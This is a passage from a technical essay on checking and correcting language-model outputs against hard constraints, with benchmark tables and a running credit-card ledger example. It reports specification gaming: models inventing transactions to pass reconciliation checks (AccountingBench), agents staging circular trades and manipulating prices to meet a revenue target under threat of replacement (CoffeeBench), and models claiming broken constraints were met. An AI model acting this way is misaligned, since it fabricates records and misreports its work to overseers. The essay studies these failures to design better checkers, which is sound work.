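Here r is the total probability of the tokens it rejected before the first valid one, and n is the number of rejections across both rounds. Single estimates are rough but correct on average. In the three-digit example, the estimate after the digit 1 is 1 a quarter of the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time, and 1/4 half of the time, which averages to the true share of 1/2.

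Lipkin and colleagues compared several methods using Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters.

| Task | No constraint | One output with blocking | Ten whole outputs, invalid ones discarded | Five drafts with blocking and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON documents | 68.3% | 78.1% | 84.5% | 90.3% |
| Goals in a planning language | 3.2% | 18.0% | 20.5% | 52.8% |
| Database queries | 53.0% | 56.9% | 60.0% | 60.8% |

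The correction helped most with planning goals, where the base model almost always failed, and made little difference to database queries. For JSON, it took longer than writing ten whole outputs, but for planning goals it took less time. Newer models make fewer errors of this kind, so they probably have less to gain.

Dang and colleagues improve the drafts themselves by training a small statistical model to estimate how likely each partial draft is to lead to a valid ending. With 16 drafts, this raised the share of correct function calls in JSON from 69.7% to 71.6%, but writing took three to ten times as long as without constraints.

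### Why training can't replace the checks

All these methods add work to every output, so it would be convenient to train a model to follow the rules by itself. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, prove that training can't always achieve this without distorting the model's probabilities. Their ideal is the original model with its invalid outputs removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up equally:

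ideal probability of y = a(y) × b(y) / Z

Here a(y) is the original model's probability of writing y, b(y) is 1 if y obeys the rule and 0 otherwise, and Z is the total probability of valid outputs. Sampling whole outputs and discarding invalid ones gives exactly this distribution.

Ordinary fine-tuning can't match it because it never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero, so invalid outputs remain possible. The proof goes further and covers any model that computes each token reasonably fast:

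1. Take a model that writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a rule that accepts only correct solutions. A program can check a solution quickly.
2. The ideal distribution contains only solvable puzzles, since an unsolvable one has no correct solution.
3. A model that matched the ideal would therefore give a puzzle a probability above zero only if it was solvable. Computing that probability would take one quick pass over the puzzle.
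4. This would be a fast test for whether any such puzzle has a solution. The problem is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no fast test exists.

The proof shows that no training method works for every rule, but training can still work for some rules. For example, if the only requirement is a fixed opening, the original model can match the ideal exactly by continuing from that opening.

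Training can still make whole-output checks practical. The researchers' method, GUARD, trains a model towards the ideal and then discards any invalid outputs. In one test, a 30-token text had to contain the word "amazing". The original model did so in 0.23% of attempts, or about one in 435. Training raised the rate almost 180-fold, so two or three attempts were usually enough, and the texts remained close to the ideal. Asking for the word in the prompt also raised the success rate, but the model then tended to use it near the beginning, and its texts were less varied.

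### Matching the interval to the constraint

A document often needs checks at several intervals. A ledger program could block malformed dates while the model writes, check the balance after each entry, and test for missing payments at the end.

| Constraint | Example | When to check | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Every amount has two decimals | Every token | Block the token |
| Format within a length limit | A JSON record of at most 128 tokens | Every token, looking ahead to the limit | Block the token |
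| Single step or running total | The card stays under $2,000 | Every step | Rewrite the step |
| Future obligation | Rent is due on day ten | Every step, with the money reserved | Rewrite the step |
| Choices that interact | The cheapest order for visiting ten cities | Every few steps if the search is slow | Go back several steps |
| Finished whole | Budget shares total 100% | At the end, and earlier if the total passes 100% | Revise the shares |
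| Judgement by a second model | The sights suit the traveller | Selected steps or the finished plan | Compare alternatives |
| Realistic mix of many outputs | Artificial customers resemble real ones | Whole outputs, or weighted drafts | Discard or reweight |

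## Writing corrections the model can act on

When a program rejects a purchase that would put the card $5 over its limit, the model has to propose something else. The retry estimates in the previous section were based on every attempt having the same chance of passing. A useful violation report raises the next attempt's chance, but that chance can fall as failed attempts accumulate in the conversation.

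### Who should judge

In the simplest correction loop, a model criticises and revises its own answers, with no outside checker. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared this loop with one that uses a sound external checker, testing GPT-4 on four kinds of problem. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it assigns colours to points so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it plans moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another, and Mystery Blocksworld disguises the same puzzles with unrelated words. GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each kind, with up to 15 rounds of correction.

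| Share solved | One attempt | Self-critique | Checker, "wrong" only | Checker, first error | Checker, all errors | 15 plain retries | 25 plain retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | – | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

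For the plain retries, the researchers sent the same prompt again, without feedback or earlier attempts, until the checker accepted an answer.

Self-critique did worse than a single attempt in three of the four tasks, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. It rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings and 100 of 103 valid Mystery Blocksworld plans. Given expressions that equalled 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but called only 79.1% correct. Its criticisms of colourings often mentioned connections that weren't in the graph.

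In Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld tests, naming the first impossible move raised the success rate from 60% to 87%, too large a difference to be chance with 100 problems, while 25 plain retries reached only 72%. These results don't fit their conclusion that most of the improvement came from having many guesses and a sound checker, and that the content of the feedback mattered little. Blocksworld is also more like a ledger than the number and colouring puzzles are, because every move changes what is possible next.

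### LLM-Modulo and reasoning models

In *Position* (2024), the same group (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues) proposed LLM-Modulo, a general design for such loops. A model proposes a plan, and programs called critics each test one aspect of it, such as its timing or use of resources. The loop returns a plan only if every critic for a hard constraint accepts it. The design lets language models judge style, but not hard constraints.

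A controller merges the critics' objections into one prompt. An objection can be a bare rejection, a single error, a list of all errors, or a suggested alternative. The controller can also change the prompt to draw out a different kind of plan. People supply the rules and clarify the request at the start, but they stay out of the retries because taking part would use too much of their time, and a person who knows the answer might give it away through the prompts.

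Any plan this loop accepts obeys the rules its critics check, but the loop never finishes if the model never proposes a valid plan. With 15 rounds of feedback, the loop solved 82% of Blocksworld problems but only about 10% of the disguised ones, for which the model rarely produced a plausible plan.

Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, then put o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, into the loop.

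| Task | One attempt | In the loop | Rounds | Most that plain retries could solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, plans of 20 or more moves | 24% | 98% | 7 | 85% |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 13% | 44% | 7 | 61% |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 64% | 94% | 10 | almost 100% |
| TravelPlanner | 10% | 65% | 10 | 65% |
| Trips to ten cities | 4% | 16% | 4 | 15% |

The researchers didn't test plain retries, so the last column is an estimate. If every problem had the same chance p of success in one attempt, n attempts would solve a share of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and differences in difficulty could only lower that share. Extra attempts alone can't explain the Blocksworld result, where detailed feedback had also helped GPT-4. They could explain the results on the two travel tasks only if all the requests were equally hard, which is unlikely, so feedback probably helped there too. The loop raised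 the cost of 180 TravelPlanner requests from $68 to $432.

Newer models can gain more from a checker. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), models wrote formal proofs about programs and used error messages from a proof checker and a solver to revise them. Across 1,000 evaluations, the share of correct proofs rose from 56.4% to 79.7%, and for Opus it rose from 54.5% to 97.5%. These figures compare first answers with final ones, so the extra attempts account for some of the gain.

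The argument for an outside judge still holds, because in the DriftBench experiments described earlier, models from 2026 marked nearly all the constraints they had stretched or broken as met.

### When the feedback is exact

A revision can fail because the feedback was poor or because the model didn't use it well. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to give models nearly ideal feedback. GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answers, explained each error without revealing the solution. Detailed explanations worked much better than simply marking answers wrong. After ten rounds, Llama-4-Maverick solved 73% of the problems in a mathematics competition with explanations, compared with 47% without them.

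Even so, the models' accuracy levelled off below what they could have reached by using all the feedback. On multiple-choice questions, they often returned to the same one or two wrong options instead of trying the others. Raising the temperature and rejecting answers the model had already given helped, but didn't raise accuracy all the way to that level. Some of the feedback was wrong or unclear, since a language model wrote it.

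Another group, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, removed that problem by using a program to write the feedback. They tested 19 models on three families of constraints, with 480 cases in each:

- **Exact length:** the text has an exact number of words, between 10 and 500, and includes certain words or phrases.
- **Lexical:** certain words appear in the text, at given positions or at the ends of sentences.
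- **Compositional:** the text has a set number of sentences and either avoids certain words or keeps each sentence within a length range.

After every draft, the program reported all remaining violations. If a text had 112 words instead of 100, for example, the report gave both numbers and an instruction to delete 12 words. Each model could revise its draft up to eight times.

| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, final | Lexical, final | Compositional, final | Mean of the final scores |
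|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

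The strongest models nearly solved these tasks, and they reached exact lengths by revising their drafts. GPT-5.6 Sol met the constraints in 5% of first drafts, 63% of drafts after two revisions and 96% after four. Model size did not reliably predict the results, since Llama 3.1 8B did much better than a Qwen3 model four times as large.

A model with near-perfect scores on short texts may still fail to complete a long ledger. It can rewrite a short text in full after each bad draft, but in a ledger, an accepted purchase can make later entries impossible. Small failure rates also add up. If a model had a 99.8% chance of eventually producing an acceptable version of each step, independently of the others, it would have only a 48% chance of completing 365 steps. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because many ledger lines are easier than hitting an exact word count.

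### Why some models stay stuck

Models that write worse first drafts have more to fix, so Jiang and colleagues gave different models the same drafts in 240 of the exact-length cases. When revising drafts by Llama 3.1 8B, Llama succeeded in 76% of cases, Gemma 2 9B in 34%, Qwen3 14B in 17% and GLM-4 9B in 13%. The other three models succeeded in 8% to 25% of cases with their own drafts, while Llama fixed 81% to 85% of those same drafts, so the gap in success rates came from how the models revised.

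The researchers then measured how closely each model follows a request. They took fixed texts, asked for between 1 and 50 words more or fewer, and compared the requested change with the actual one. The arithmetic behind a series of revisions is simple:

new error = old error + actual change in length

If a model always makes half of the requested change, a draft that is 40 words too long will be 20 over after one correction, then 10, then 5. If the model changes nothing, the draft stays 40 words over, however accurate the feedback is.

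Qwen3-30B-A3B was close to the second case, with a median change of zero for every request from 10 words fewer to 20 words more. Qwen3 32B cut too much when asked to shorten a text and added too little when asked to lengthen one. The ability to follow a correction depends heavily on training. Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90% of the time, while the version without instruction training did so 31% of the time.

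These patterns held on new texts but were only modestly useful for predicting what happened over several rounds. Using a separate curve for each model instead of a shared one reduced the average prediction error from 17.5 to 15.5 words. For six of the nine models in that test, predicting no change was more accurate than using the model's own curve.

In failed runs, the model usually repeated an earlier draft exactly. This happened in 85% of failed exact-length runs, 79% of lexical ones and 90% of compositional ones. In each family, the last three drafts were identical in about half or more of the failures.

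Repetition also predicted later failure. Among exact-length cases still unsolved after four revisions, the odds of success in the next four were about 95% lower at the highest possible rate of repetition than with no repetition. This estimate adjusts for the size of the remaining error and several other differences, but it doesn't show that repetition causes failure.

More revisions rarely fixed these runs. The researchers continued 144 failed runs to 32 revisions, and only 12 succeeded, 10 of them from Llama 3.1 8B.

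Jiang and colleagues tested whether the earlier conversation kept models stuck. They took runs that had begun to repeat and deleted everything except the task, the current draft and its violation report.

| Exact-length runs that had begun to repeat | Final success, full conversation | Final success, earlier conversation deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 83 runs | 10.8% | 21.7% |
| GLM-4 9B, 120 runs | 3.3% | 8.3% |

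Deleting the earlier conversation raised both models' chance of writing something new in the next draft by more than 40 percentage points, but most runs still failed. In nine other combinations of model and task, the change in that chance ranged from −61 to +36 points. Final success changed by only −1 to +6 points in eight of them, and the ninth had only 11 runs. A different draft is therefore a weak sign of progress, and testers should count accepted steps instead.

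### Three violation reports for one purchase

When the model proposes the $620 purchase in the card ledger, a program could return any of these reports:

| Content | Violation report |
|---|---|
| Bare rejection | Invalid entry. Try again. |
| Rule and excess | Credit limit exceeded. The balance would be $2,005, which is $5 over the $2,000 limit. |
| Rule, excess and alternatives | Credit limit exceeded. The balance would be $2,005, which is $5 over the $2,000 limit. You can record a purchase of up to $615, or a card payment of at least $5 before this purchase. |

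Good evidence supports naming the rule and giving figures. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in a given situation, and a solver checked the answers against the safety requirements. The model got 55.4% right without feedback, 58.5% when told only that an answer was rejected, 80.0% when also told which requirements it violated, and 98.5% when also given a counterexample. The counterexample gave specific values for which the answer broke the requirements, as the $2,005 balance does here.

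This differs from most of the GPT-4 results, where a bare rejection did about as well as a detailed one. One possible reason is that Hall and Eiers ran the model at temperature zero. A bare rejection hardly changes the prompt, so the model is likely to give much the same answer. A newer model may also make better use of the details.

The evidence for listing alternatives comes from *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026). Two small open models planned short sequences of commands in 50 text adventure games, with four attempts per game. In one game, a model tried to open a chest that was already open.

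| Feedback after an invalid command | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 28% | 16% |
| Location and rejected command | 36% | 18% |
| The same, plus valid commands, as JSON | 72% | 58% |
| The same, plus valid commands, as ordinary prose | 70% | 58% |

Almost all of the gain came from the valid commands, and JSON worked no better than prose. Extra attempts didn't make up for missing information. In a subset of 15 games, models that received only the original error message solved no more with eight attempts than with four.

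Results from these games probably overstate how much listing alternatives would help with a ledger. A list of up to 12 valid commands may include the winning move, and the feedback without the list didn't explain why the command had failed. A model told that a purchase is $5 too high can work out the $615 itself. But the program has already calculated that figure, so including it takes almost no extra work and removes a chance for an arithmetic error.

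The program should test each alternative against every rule before offering it, because an alternative that fails the next check wastes an attempt. For example, if a $12.99 subscription charge is due before the next card payment, the largest safe purchase is $602.01, not $615. A card payment is possible only if the bank account holds enough money.

Suggesting alternatives in a correction can also distort the output. A model that reads "up to $615" may record exactly $615, and a dataset built this way would have too many purchases right at the limit. A television with a fixed price of $620 can't be changed to cost $615, so the report should instead suggest a cheaper item, making a payment first, or skipping the purchase. PersonaLedger's next_prompt leaves such choices to the model.

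If one step breaks several rules, the checker's report should list every violation, because a model given only one at a time may fix a date and still exceed a limit. In a finished ledger, a wrong balance carries forward, so the report should give the earliest error and leave out those that merely follow from it.

### Detecting repeats and starting again

A program can compare each new proposal with the ones it has already rejected. It should compare the date, merchant and amount rather than the text, so that "$620" and "620.00" count as the same amount. If the model repeats a rejected proposal, the last correction didn't work, and sending it again is unlikely to help.

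The next remedy is to restart from the last valid state. The program builds a new prompt from the current balance, the unpaid bills, a few recent entries and the latest violation report, and leaves out the failed attempts. Self-conditioning is one reason to do this, but deleting conversations has had mixed results, so a restart is worth trying once or twice but not relying on.

The fresh prompt must also differ from any prompt that has already failed. In some of the runs Jiang and colleagues studied, the model had repeated its draft at the first revision, so deleting the conversation recreated the prompt that had produced the repeat. Adding alternatives to the report or raising the temperature avoids another repeat.

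*Once-More* (Gao, Ng and Wang, 2026) makes a model less likely to repeat rejected text by changing its token probabilities. The model writes in short units, such as a sentence or an equation, and a second copy of the model judges the units about which the first was most uncertain. After a rejection, the model tries again with the feedback in its prompt, and the software lowers the probability of the tokens it chose before, with the largest reductions where it was least certain. For example, halving a token's probability from 70% to 35% raises the total for the alternatives from 30% to 65%. If the new unit also fails, the software goes back to the last accepted unit and continues from there.

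| Qwen3-14B | Mathematics competition | Graduate-level science questions |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 26.7% | 48.0% |
| Lower probabilities only | 30.3% | 48.4% |
| Feedback only | 33.3% | 51.5% |
| Both | 36.7% | 55.6% |

The competition has only 30 problems, so the full gain is about three problems. Units of one to four sentences worked about equally well, but the gain largely disappeared with units of 128 sentences. The method also needs access to token probabilities, which not every provider offers.

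Unlike the method of Gao and colleagues, a ledger program shouldn't skip checks when the model is confident. They acknowledge that confident errors can get through, and checking a balance takes almost no computation. They also report that their method can get stuck in loops when the original error is far back in the text.

### Backing up further

Rewriting the latest step can't help if an earlier one caused the problem. In *SymDiag* (2026), a system for repairing written reasoning, the model edits a single step if the error affects only that step, such as a slip in algebra. If the error has spread, the model rewrites everything from the earliest faulty step.

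In the ten-day budget described earlier, the faulty step was the purchase that used up the rent money, although it broke no rule at the time. The program can find this step by testing its saved states for a valid completion. If a state has no valid completion, no later state has one either, so the program can start in the middle and discard half of the remaining states after each test, which takes about seven tests for 100 states. The program then restores the last state that can still be completed and gives the model the amount it must keep for the rent. Without that amount, the model may make the same purchase again.

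When an exact test would take too long, the program can go back one step, then two, then four, and let the model continue from each point. It can also decide at random when to go back, as VGB does.

### Calling a solver

If a valid completion exists but the model keeps missing it, a solver may find it quickly. Valmeekam and colleagues gave 600 Blocksworld problems to o1-preview and to Fast Downward, a standard planning program. o1-preview solved 97.8% of them, averaging 40 seconds per problem. Fast Downward solved them all on a personal computer, averaging 0.12 seconds per problem, at almost no cost.

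Kambhampati and colleagues agree that a solver can be far more efficient when it can handle the whole problem. They still argue for putting a language model in the loop because many real requests include preferences and background knowledge that nobody has written as formal rules. For example, a solver asked for any valid itinerary might put a family in the cheapest room near the airport every night.

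The solver can find several valid ways to finish, and the model can choose the one that suits the traveller. In a ledger, the solver might return a schedule of bill payments that keeps the account above zero, while the model still chooses the everyday purchases.

### Stopping and asking a person

The program should decide when to stop, because a model may not recognise that a task is impossible. Valmeekam and colleagues changed 100 Blocksworld problems so that no plan could reach the goal. The model o1-preview identified 27 of them as impossible and wrote a full, invalid plan for 54. On a disguised version of Blocksworld, it also labelled 11.5% of solvable problems impossible. A model's refusal therefore doesn't prove that no plan exists, as a solver's completed search would.

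A limit on retries is still necessary because a solver may not finish. The right limit depends on the model and the task. On exact length, GLM-5.2's success rate rose from 42% to 69% between the fourth and eighth revisions, so a limit of four would have prevented many successes. On lexical constraints, it gained less than two points over the same revisions. A developer can record how many steps the model repairs on each attempt and set the limit where further attempts rarely succeed.

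| What the program finds | What it does next |
|---|---|
| A new proposal breaks a rule | Returns a report with the rule, the figures and valid alternatives |
| The model repeats a rejected proposal | Removes the failed attempts and restarts from the last valid state with a changed prompt |
| The current state has no valid completion | Goes back to the last state that has one |
| A completion exists, but the model reaches its retry limit | Calls a solver |
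| No valid completion exists even from the start | Stops and asks a person which rule to change |
| The solver runs out of time | Stops and asks a person for more time or a simpler request |

When the program stops, it should keep the last valid state and mark the document unfinished. HiMAP-Travel returned its best attempt after three failures, which is reasonable for a benchmark but risky for someone booking a trip.

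The person needs a specific decision to make rather than a transcript of failed attempts. In the earlier example of an $80 bill due the day before wages arrive, the program could show that the account is $30 short and offer a choice between transferring $30 from savings and paying a day late with a $25 fee. Once the person chooses, the program updates the state or the rule, and the model continues from the last accepted entry.

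## Testing the checker and the whole loop

A card ledger can pass every test in the loop and still be wrong in three ways. First, the rules may not cover the error. If nobody wrote a rule about the bank account, a model can pay $1,000 to the card from an account that holds $300. Second, the rule may be right but the checker's code faulty. A program that stops reading a number at the comma reads a $1,020 purchase as $1 and accepts it. Third, the rules and code may both be right, but the model may follow a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. To fit a $620 television into $615 of credit, it could record a $5 refund that never happened.

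Soundness excludes only the misread comma, not the overdrawn account or the invented refund.

### Books that balance with invented entries

Penrose Labs, a research group in New York, found invented entries on a large scale with AccountingBench, its 2025 test. The test uses a year of data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. A model must close the company's books each month and pass reconciliation checks, which compare the books with outside records such as bank statements. Penrose then compared the model's balances with those of certified accountants.

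According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountants' after the first month, but later were more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars. An error of 1% a month in the same direction would have reached only about 12% after a year, so the later months probably went worse than the first. Models put transactions in the wrong categories and recorded some before fully interpreting the source data. They then had trouble correcting these entries and eventually stopped trying.

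Even so, the accounts kept passing the checks. According to Penrose, as quoted by readers on frontpage, a Hacker News mirror, the models invented transactions or pulled in unrelated ones to make the totals match. The prompt explicitly forbade this. The models could write and run their own Python tools, so the errors can't be explained by the lack of a calculator.

This kind of check is easy to defeat. If the books are $400 short of the bank statement, a made-up $400 deposit closes the gap, and so does a real $400 deposit that belongs to another account. Including the size of the gap in a violation report usually helps a model, but here the model can also use it to work out how large the false entry has to be. A better rule would require every entry to match exactly one line of the source records by date and amount, with no line used twice. That would stop invented and duplicated transactions,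 though a model could still file a real one under the wrong category.

AccountingBench used models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes a 2026 test in which newer models work on month-end closes. A model may notice a discrepancy early and then omit or contradict it in the final journal entry. Faulty reasoning was the main cause of 79% of Claude Fable 5's failures and 75% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* covers another test, in which the best of 19 general models was 77.3% accurate on 101 accounting workflows. None of these figures measures how often a model makes up an entry to get past a check.

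### Trading in circles

An entry that records a real transaction can also defeat a rule's purpose. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee trade with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. A language model runs each firm, and ordinary code keeps the accounts. When the models' only goal was to maximise profit over 90 days, the roaster under test never traded with its rival.

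The researchers then gave both roasters a target of $20,000 in revenue within 30 days. The prompt said that the board would replace them if they missed it, that revenue was the only measure, and that the method was up to them. On the first day, GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two roasters each sell the other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 per kilogram, when consumers would pay at most about $30. Each firm would book $30,000 of revenue and end up with as much coffee as before.

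Whether the trade happened depended on the rival. This table counts the runs, out of three, that contained a circular trade at an inflated price:

| Model running the rival | Revenue target | Profit target | Profit target, stock revalued at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused because the revenue would have "no real economic substance". But three runs are very few, and a model that accepted half the time would still refuse all three times in one case out of eight.

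The goods changed hands and the software booked the sales according to accounting rules, so a checker for the accounts would have accepted all of them. The problem was the target, which was a poor substitute for what a board wants from a company.

At first, the profit target had no rule for writing down overpriced stock. Firms could sell each other a kilogram of green coffee for $12,000 when it had cost them about $7. Each booked almost $12,000 of profit, because the kilogram it bought stayed on its books as stock worth $12,000. Under the new rule, the software wrote down leftover stock to recent market prices at the end of the run. The number of runs with circular trades fell from six in twelve to one.

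But the two GPT-6 Astra agents then influenced the market price by ending their specialty coffee sales to retailers before the run was over. Without recent sales, the software used a fixed ceiling price, and the agents sold their specialty stock to each other at the highest price the software allowed.

Adding one sentence to the prompt, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud, stopped the trades at inflated prices. The agents then pursued the target by legitimate means, such as selling below cost. In AccountingBench, however, an explicit ban did not stop the invented transactions. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a ban in the prompt is clearly not reliable.

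### How retries multiply a checker's mistakes

A checker's occasional mistakes matter much more in a loop than they do for a single output. Suppose 10% of a model's proposals are valid, and the checker accepts all of these and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 proposals, it accepts the 100 valid ones and 45 of the 900 invalid ones. So 45 of the 145 accepted outputs, or 31%, are invalid. In general, if p is the share of valid proposals and f the share of invalid ones that the checker accepts,

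invalid share of accepted outputs = f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

With the same checker and a model that gets 90% of its proposals right, the share is only 0.6%. The 5% error rate does the most damage when the model is weak or the task is hard, which is also when a developer is most likely to want a loop.

Retries do not change the 31%, but they turn more and more rejected attempts into accepted outputs:

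| Attempts allowed | Valid output | Invalid output | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% | 46% |
| 10 | 55% | 25% | 21% |
| No limit | 69% | 31% | 0% |

With one attempt, the loop usually returns nothing, and it returns a wrong ledger in fewer than one case in twenty. With no limit on attempts, it always returns a ledger, but nearly a third of the time that ledger is wrong. More attempts can't lower that error rate, because each attempt has the same odds.

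The results are worse if tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 50% of proposals valid, and half are hard, with 1% valid. After one attempt, 13% of accepted outputs are invalid, because most of them come from easy tasks. With unlimited retries, the hard tasks also produce accepted outputs, 83% of them invalid, and the overall share rises to 44%. If an invalid output does as much harm as a valid one does good, the best limit in this example is four attempts, even ignoring the resources each attempt uses. A task that has failed four times is probably hard, so the next output accepted for it is more likely to be invalid than valid.

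Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. They generated at least 200 programs per problem, used a benchmark's original tests as the checker, and then ran a much larger set of tests to find the wrong programs it had accepted. Accepted programs were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many retries they had. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it was zero in some cases where the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the benefit of a right one.

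The models are from 2024, but the arithmetic applies to any model. Much of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests, so improving a few weak rules may remove most false acceptances.

For arithmetic in a ledger, f should be zero if the code is right. For an error that no rule covers, f is 100%. Between these extremes, measuring f on first drafts may underestimate it for a loop, because a model that receives violation reports revises its output towards whatever the checker accepts, including errors the checker misses.

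### Planting violations

A tester can measure f by breaking one rule in each of several valid ledgers. One copy goes a cent over the limit, another lacks a subscription charge, another repeats a payment, and another has a comma in an amount. The tester should also run the checker on unaltered valid ledgers, including one with a balance of exactly $2,000.

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) shows why a checker should also be tested on examples without errors. Panda tested language models as checkers of financial statements, changing single figures in the accounts of 43 large US companies by 0.5% to 20%. The comparison of models used 43 clean statements and 62 with a visible error. In nine of the 14 complete model runs, the model flagged at least 95% of the clean statements as wrong. A model that flags every statement catches every planted error, so a test without clean statements would have made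 it look excellent.

The format of the figures also affects how many errors a checker catches. One run had no false alarms and caught every error in the exact figures, but it caught only 79% when the figures were rounded as they are in real reports. A tester should therefore plant errors in documents formatted like those the checker will receive. Here too, errors from the model's own earlier ledgers are better than invented ones.

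If a checker catches all of n varied violations, its true miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. That bound is 5% for 60 planted violations and 1% for 300. The violations have to differ in their amounts, dates and formats, because repeating the same test on an ordinary program gives the same result every time.

### Recomputing the balances

A second program should recalculate every balance from the individual entries, using none of the checker's code. If both programs share a function that misreads $1,020 as $1, they will produce the same wrong balance, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

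Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used this kind of recalculation in their scoring for *FinBalance*. They gave six models invoices, bank statements and contracts, and asked for journal entries and a final balance sheet. A program then used each model's entries to calculate a second balance sheet. For DeepSeek Chat, the program's sheet was right 47.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the model's own sheet. Three other models had gaps of 26 to 31 percentage points. These models often produced usable entries but added them up wrongly, an error that a program can fix.

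Replaying would not have exposed the invented transactions in AccountingBench, because they were there to make the totals come out right. To find them, the tester has to trace entries back to their sources. In one set of FinBalance tests, 52% of the entries with the correct accounts and amount cited the wrong documents, an error that a checker testing only amounts would miss. Stronger instructions about citations lowered this rate by only 1.4 points.

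### Auditing a sample by hand

Planted violations test only the rules someone thought of. To find missing rules, a person has to read accepted outputs and compare them with the original request.

*Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) audited a checker for trip plans. GPT-4.1 wrote 100 itineraries, and two of the researchers compared the checker's list of satisfied and broken constraints with their own reading of each itinerary. The checker was exactly right in 95 cases, and the other five had minor discrepancies, such as a misread constraint.

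With 100 cases, the true share of itineraries with a discrepancy could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. That share isn't the same as f, because a discrepancy can make a checker too strict as well as too lenient. The two researchers also judged the cases together, so the audit doesn't measure how often two people would disagree. This accuracy was good enough for comparing average scores between methods, which was their purpose. A loop that retries until the checker accepts would need a separate estimate of f.

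For a loop, the tester should sample accepted and rejected outputs separately to measure how many errors get through and how much valid work the checker rejects. The tester should look more closely at outputs that needed many retries, because they tend to come from harder tasks, where false acceptances are more common.

### Comparing at equal cost

A loop that calls the model three times per entry should do better than one call, even if its violation reports are useless. A fair test gives each arrangement the same requests and the same amount to spend:

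| Arrangement | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the money spent on longer reasoning or a stronger model | Whether the loop is worth building |
| Checker with plain retries | What the checker adds without feedback |
| Checker with violation reports | What the reports add to plain retries |

Yuan and colleagues did not run such a comparison for PersonaLedger.

The loop's own checker can't provide the final score, because every output that leaves the loop has already passed it. Stroebl and colleagues make the same point about their programs. If they had scored the programs with the same tests they used to select them, they would have missed the false acceptances. The score should come from the independent recalculation and the hand audit.

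The comparison also has to count every request, including those the loop did not finish. Suppose a loop finishes 80 of 100 ledgers and 76 are correct, while the model alone finishes all 100 and 78 are correct. Among finished ledgers, the loop scores 95% and the model alone scores 78%, even though the loop produced two fewer correct ledgers.

### What to log

Totals like these depend on a log that records detection, repair and abandonment separately. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the transcript contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response removed the error.

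That last result is less bad than it sounds, because the study includes only failed runs, and a run with a successful repair would often have succeeded and been left out. The study also used a language model to do the classification. Still, the result shows that the number of errors a system detects is a poor guide to how many it fixes.

A plain text search, which doesn't depend on the classification, also found that a content filter stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs of one system. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A ledger program could similarly return its last draft after a crash. The log should therefore record which attempt produced the final output and whether the checker accepted it.

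| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
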